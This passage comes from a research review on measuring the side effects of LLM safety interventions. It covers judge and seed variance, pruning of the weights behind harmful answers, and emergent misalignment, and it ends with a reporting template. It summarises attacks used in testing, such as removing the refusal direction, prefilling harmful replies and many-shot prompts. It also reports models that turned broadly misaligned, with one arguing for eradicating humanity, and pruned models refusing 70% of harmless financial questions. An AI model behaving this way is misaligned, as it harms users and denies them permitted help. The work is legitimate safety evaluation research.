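Taken literally, changing one behaviour "without side effects" would mean that the model answers every other request exactly as before. No fine-tuning achieves this, and nobody could test every request. A testable claim names the other behaviours in advance and sets a limit on how much each may change. If *m* is the score on one of these behaviours and *δ* is the largest acceptable change, the claim is

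−δ < m_after − m_before < δ

To rule out an unacceptable side effect, the whole margin of error has to lie within the limits the researcher would accept. Suppose the researcher would accept a 2-point loss in maths accuracy, and the measured loss is 1 point, with a margin of error of 3 points either way. The measured loss isn't statistically significant, but the true loss could be as large as 4 points, so the experiment hasn't ruled out an unacceptable side effect.

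Besides the behaviour they want to change, researchers should measure:

- refusal of harmless requests, especially ones that sound dangerous or touch on a sensitive subject;
- reasoning and knowledge, with written answers as well as multiple choice;
- ability and refusal in other languages;
- longer conversations, where earlier turns can weaken refusal;
- unusual prompts, such as jailbreaks and encoded text;
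- safety after further training, since customers may fine-tune the model again.

### Damaged models that look safe or unsafe

A model that can write only nonsense can't explain how to poison someone, so a judge that looks for usable instructions will rate it as safe. A keyword test like Wei and colleagues' will rate the same model as unsafe.

Some of the pruned models in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) answered harmful requests with off-topic text or one repeated character, and a keyword test counted this as a successful attack. The researchers relied instead on StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores answers from 0 to 1 for both willingness to comply and useful detail. This stops nonsense from counting as harm, but a low score can then mean either a safe model or a broken one, so the model's ability needs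 to be measured separately.

Trained judges can also misclassify replies from damaged models. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* tested four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 1,840 harmful requests, after LoRA training on tasks with checkable answers. After training on ARC, where the right answer is a single letter, some Qwen models also replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard judged many of these replies unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49% for the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and from 7% to 36% for the one with 8 billion.

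The same study tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts LoRA updates to fit the difference between a model's chat and base versions. In the most accurate SafeLoRA models, the two rates were 6% and 19%. But SafeLoRA also made the answers more coherent, so part of the apparent safety gain may only be a gain in coherence.

### Variation across seeds, settings and judges

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much safety scores vary when researchers repeat the same experiment. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral on Alpaca and Dolly, with five random seeds each, and tested 150 saved versions on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly complied with either 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Retesting a single model also gave different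 scores, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the fine-tuned Llama models less safe on average, but the ranges for the two settings overlapped. A team that trained only one model could have reached the opposite conclusion. Temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

The choice of benchmark can reverse a result. In the capability study, training the 8-billion-parameter Llama on maths made it safer on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. The two studies also found different effects from longer training. Harmfulness rose or stayed level over five epochs in Fraser and colleagues' experiments, but generally rose and then fell in the later study. This may be because Fraser and colleagues counted every answer that complied, while the later study mainly counted answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful.

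Judges are another source of variation. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate the same answers under twelve different wordings of the same instructions. The harmful-answer rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while the rate for GPT-4.1 moved by only 2.1 points. Requests involving copyright were by far the most sensitive. In the other six categories, the rate moved by at most 5.4 points. Two judges in *The Instability of Safety* gave different labels to 11% of answers, which is larger than many of the effects researchers want to detect.

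Many gains from targeted methods are smaller than these variations, such as the 1.5-point advantage of safety neurons over random ones on image requests.

Some of the judge's error cancels out when the same judge rates both models. In Zhang's experiment, models with clearly different levels of safety kept their order under all twelve wordings, while models with similar levels often swapped places. Differences between training runs don't cancel. If five runs span 9 points, as in Fraser and colleagues' extreme case, their standard deviation is probably about 4 points. By the rule of thumb for the number of runs, detecting a difference of 1.5 points would take more than 100 runs per group, and detecting a difference of 6 points would take about 7 runs per group. Most models will vary less than this one, but researchers can't estimate how much less from a single run.

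Safety comparisons can also mislead if the models differ in ability. After maths training with ordinary LoRA, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave unsafe answers to 6.9% of harmful requests and solved 68% of the maths problems. The safest SafeLoRA version lowered the unsafe rate to 2.5% but solved only 50% of the problems. Another version had an unsafe rate of 3.2% and still solved 68%. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions, both SafeLoRA versions were less safe than ordinary LoRA. The study therefore recommends choosing training settings by performance on the new task before comparing safety.

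### Removing the weights that produce harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence that researchers can remove one behaviour and leave most others intact. Instead of looking for the weights behind refusal, they looked for the weights that help a model write harmful answers once something has got past its refusals. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, in four steps:

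1. They disabled refusal by removing the refusal direction and collected each model's answers to 412 harmful requests from AdvBench.
2. They scored every weight on these answers with a version of SNIP that keeps the sign, *w* · ∂L/∂w. A negative score means that the harmful answer would become less likely without the weight.
3. They scored the weights on 412 ordinary Alpaca instructions and excluded those most important for utility.
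4. They set the remaining weights with the most negative scores to zero.

The removed group was about 0.0005% of the weights, which would be 40,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. Wei and colleagues' method for removing refusal takes out about 2,600 times as many.

Orgad and colleagues then attacked the pruned models by disabling refusal and starting each answer with the first few words of a harmful reply. On the AdvBench requests they used to compare cut-offs, pruning lowered the harmfulness score by 82% to 95% and accuracy on trivia questions by at most 5 points. The effect was smaller under the same attack on 150 requests from HEx-PHI, which they had not used to choose the weights. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned 32-billion-parameter Qwen still scored 0.46.

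The experiment had good controls, although the first was weak. Removing random weights of similar size from the same matrices changed neither harmfulness nor utility, but a model hardly depends on any random 40,000 weights. A stricter control kept the top-ranked weights and removed the same number from just below them. This reduced harmfulness less than removing the top-ranked weights did, especially under stronger attacks, so the ranking matters. Removing weights selected for trivia knowledge damaged both trivia answers and harmful answers, so the method can't isolate every ability.

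To find out whether different harms share weights, the team scored weights on one type of harm, such as malware, pruned the model using those scores, and tested it on another type, such as hate speech. They first removed any requests that belonged to both types. Pruning for one type greatly reduced harmful answers of every other type. The weights for any two types of harm also overlapped more with each other than with the weights for trivia, where the overlap was close to zero. Trivia is an easy baseline, though, because its answers are a few words long, while many harmful answers are long lists of instructions. Harmless instructions in the same format would be a stricter comparison.

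The weights weren't concentrated in one part of the model. Removing refusal weights from only five to seven consecutive blocks disabled refusal, but the team found no run of blocks covering a quarter of a model that had the same effect on harmful answers.

Pruning cost some general ability, and it had larger effects that the benchmarks didn't detect:

| Measure | Llama 8B before | After | Qwen 14B before | After |
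|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia accuracy | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
| Average of common benchmarks | 63% | 58% | 66% | 62% |
| Refuses harmless financial questions | 2% | 70% | 0% | 1% |
| Apologises before answering them | 0% | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Refuses to explain why a request is harmful | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Labels harmless requests as harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

A loss of four or five points on benchmarks is modest, but a company couldn't sell a financial assistant that refuses 70% of harmless questions. Orgad and colleagues chose their cut-offs using trivia accuracy, which didn't reveal these refusals. Both pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful if the researchers wrote the first words, though somewhat less well. So the models still had the ability but refused to use it. The team presents pruning as a way to study models, not as a finished safety measure.

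They also tested other languages, long prompts and further training. The table shows how much lower the pruned model's harmfulness score was than the unpruned model's under the same conditions.

| Test | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten languages, with a role-play jailbreak | 99% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 256 invented exchanges in which the model complies | 44% | 93% | 95% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly | 88% | 59% | 32% |

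Pruning protected Llama against prompts with up to 4 invented exchanges, keeping its score below 0.01, but with 16 exchanges the score was 0.25, no better than the unpruned model's. Fine-tuning on Dolly weakened the protection most in the largest model, even though harmful answers and general ability had seemed easier to separate in larger Qwen models. Training on just 30 harmful examples largely restored harmful answers in all three models, although some of these answers looked harmful but contained nothing useful.

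### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for eradicating humanity. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material, as *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes. Training on code was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent purpose of the bad answers seems to matter.

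Orgad and colleagues tested whether this spread depends on a small group of weights. They used three sets of bad answers: medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. For each set, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples and had it answer 1,000 further prompts. They used those answers to score the original model's weights, removed the selected weights from it, and then fine-tuned it on the same 5,000 examples.

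The pruned models learned the narrow behaviour as well as unpruned ones did, even on the 1,000 prompts used for scoring, but they gave fewer misaligned answers on other subjects with every model and training set. Removing weights selected with one training set often reduced the spread of misalignment from another, while removing random weights did not help. Removing the weights behind harmful answers helped only occasionally, so harmful answers and the spread of misalignment seem to be largely separate problems. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, pruning based on the extreme-sports data significantly reduced coding performance.

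This is some of the best evidence that choosing particular weights can limit the side effects of later training. However, the team removed the weights, and freezing them might not work as well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a few directions in a model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while projecting the same directions out of the weight updates left it at 26.6%. Restricting how weights change may therefore still let the model produce the same activations in another way.

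Measuring emergent misalignment has its own pitfalls. Many studies report one rate, based on as few as eight open-ended questions. Domingues and colleagues instead measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, with 3,202 test items. They covered eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and 13 training sets. For each behaviour, they calculated

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

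where *r* is the share of answers that show the behaviour. A value of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to size. The two newest models changed least, but for Qwen3.8 the reason may be that LoRA reached fewer parts of its unusual architecture.

Pairs of models with the same rate on the usual eight questions often differed greatly in other behaviours. In half of these pairs, at least one behaviour differed by 0.28 or more, about four times the difference that resampling the test items would produce. After training on insecure code, the average rate on the eight questions was zero, although discrimination had risen by 0.18.

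Ministral lost 6.7 points on three capability benchmarks, so part of its misalignment score may reflect damage to its abilities instead of misalignment. The misalignment benchmark excludes incoherent answers, so when a model produces many of them, its rates describe a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of answers. This applies to one Qwen model, whose share of coherent answers fell by 27 points.

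The cut-off for calling an answer misaligned can also change the size of a measured effect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) scored answers from 0 to 100 for alignment. The training method it studied reduced misalignment by 1.6 points on average when answers below 20 counted as misaligned, and by 6.7 points when answers below 40 did. The direction of the effect was the same in at least 96% of runs at every cut-off, so it is more reliable than the size.

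### A reporting template

A useful report gives the result for each run and the share of incoherent answers, and names the judge together with its exact instructions. It should also say which differences are large enough to count. If *σ* is the standard deviation between training runs and each group has *n* runs, a difference between two groups is significant at the usual 5% level when it exceeds

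t · σ · √(2/n)

where *t* comes from a standard statistical table. With five runs per group, this is about 1.5σ, or 6 points if *σ* is 4.

Researchers also need to choose the acceptable change *δ* for side effects before they see the results. Domingues and colleagues flag capability losses above 5 points, but none of the benchmark losses in the table for Orgad and colleagues' pruned models exceeds that limit. A limit of 2 points is more suitable for methods said to preserve ability, though it may require more than five runs.

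In the template below, "matched random units" means random units with the same number in each layer and the same amount of training.

| Measure | Baseline | Control group | Seeds | Smallest difference that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, both plain and disguised | Original model, and ordinary fine-tuning with equal accuracy on the new task | Matched random units | At least 5, with several answers per request | 1.5σ, with the same direction from two judges |
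| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Original model | Matched random units | At least 5 | 2 points |
| Reasoning, knowledge and written answers | Original model, and ordinary fine-tuning | Matched random units | At least 5 | 2 points on each test, not only on the average |
| Other languages | Original model in the same language | Matched random units | At least 5 | 1.5σ for safety, 2 points for ability |
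| Long conversations | Original model at the same length | Matched random units | At least 5 | 1.5σ at any length |
| Safety after further training | Original model after the same further training | Matched random units, then the same further training | At least 5 for each stage | 1.5σ |
| Emergent misalignment | Original model | Training on the same prompts with harmless answers | At least 5 | 1.5σ for each behaviour separately |
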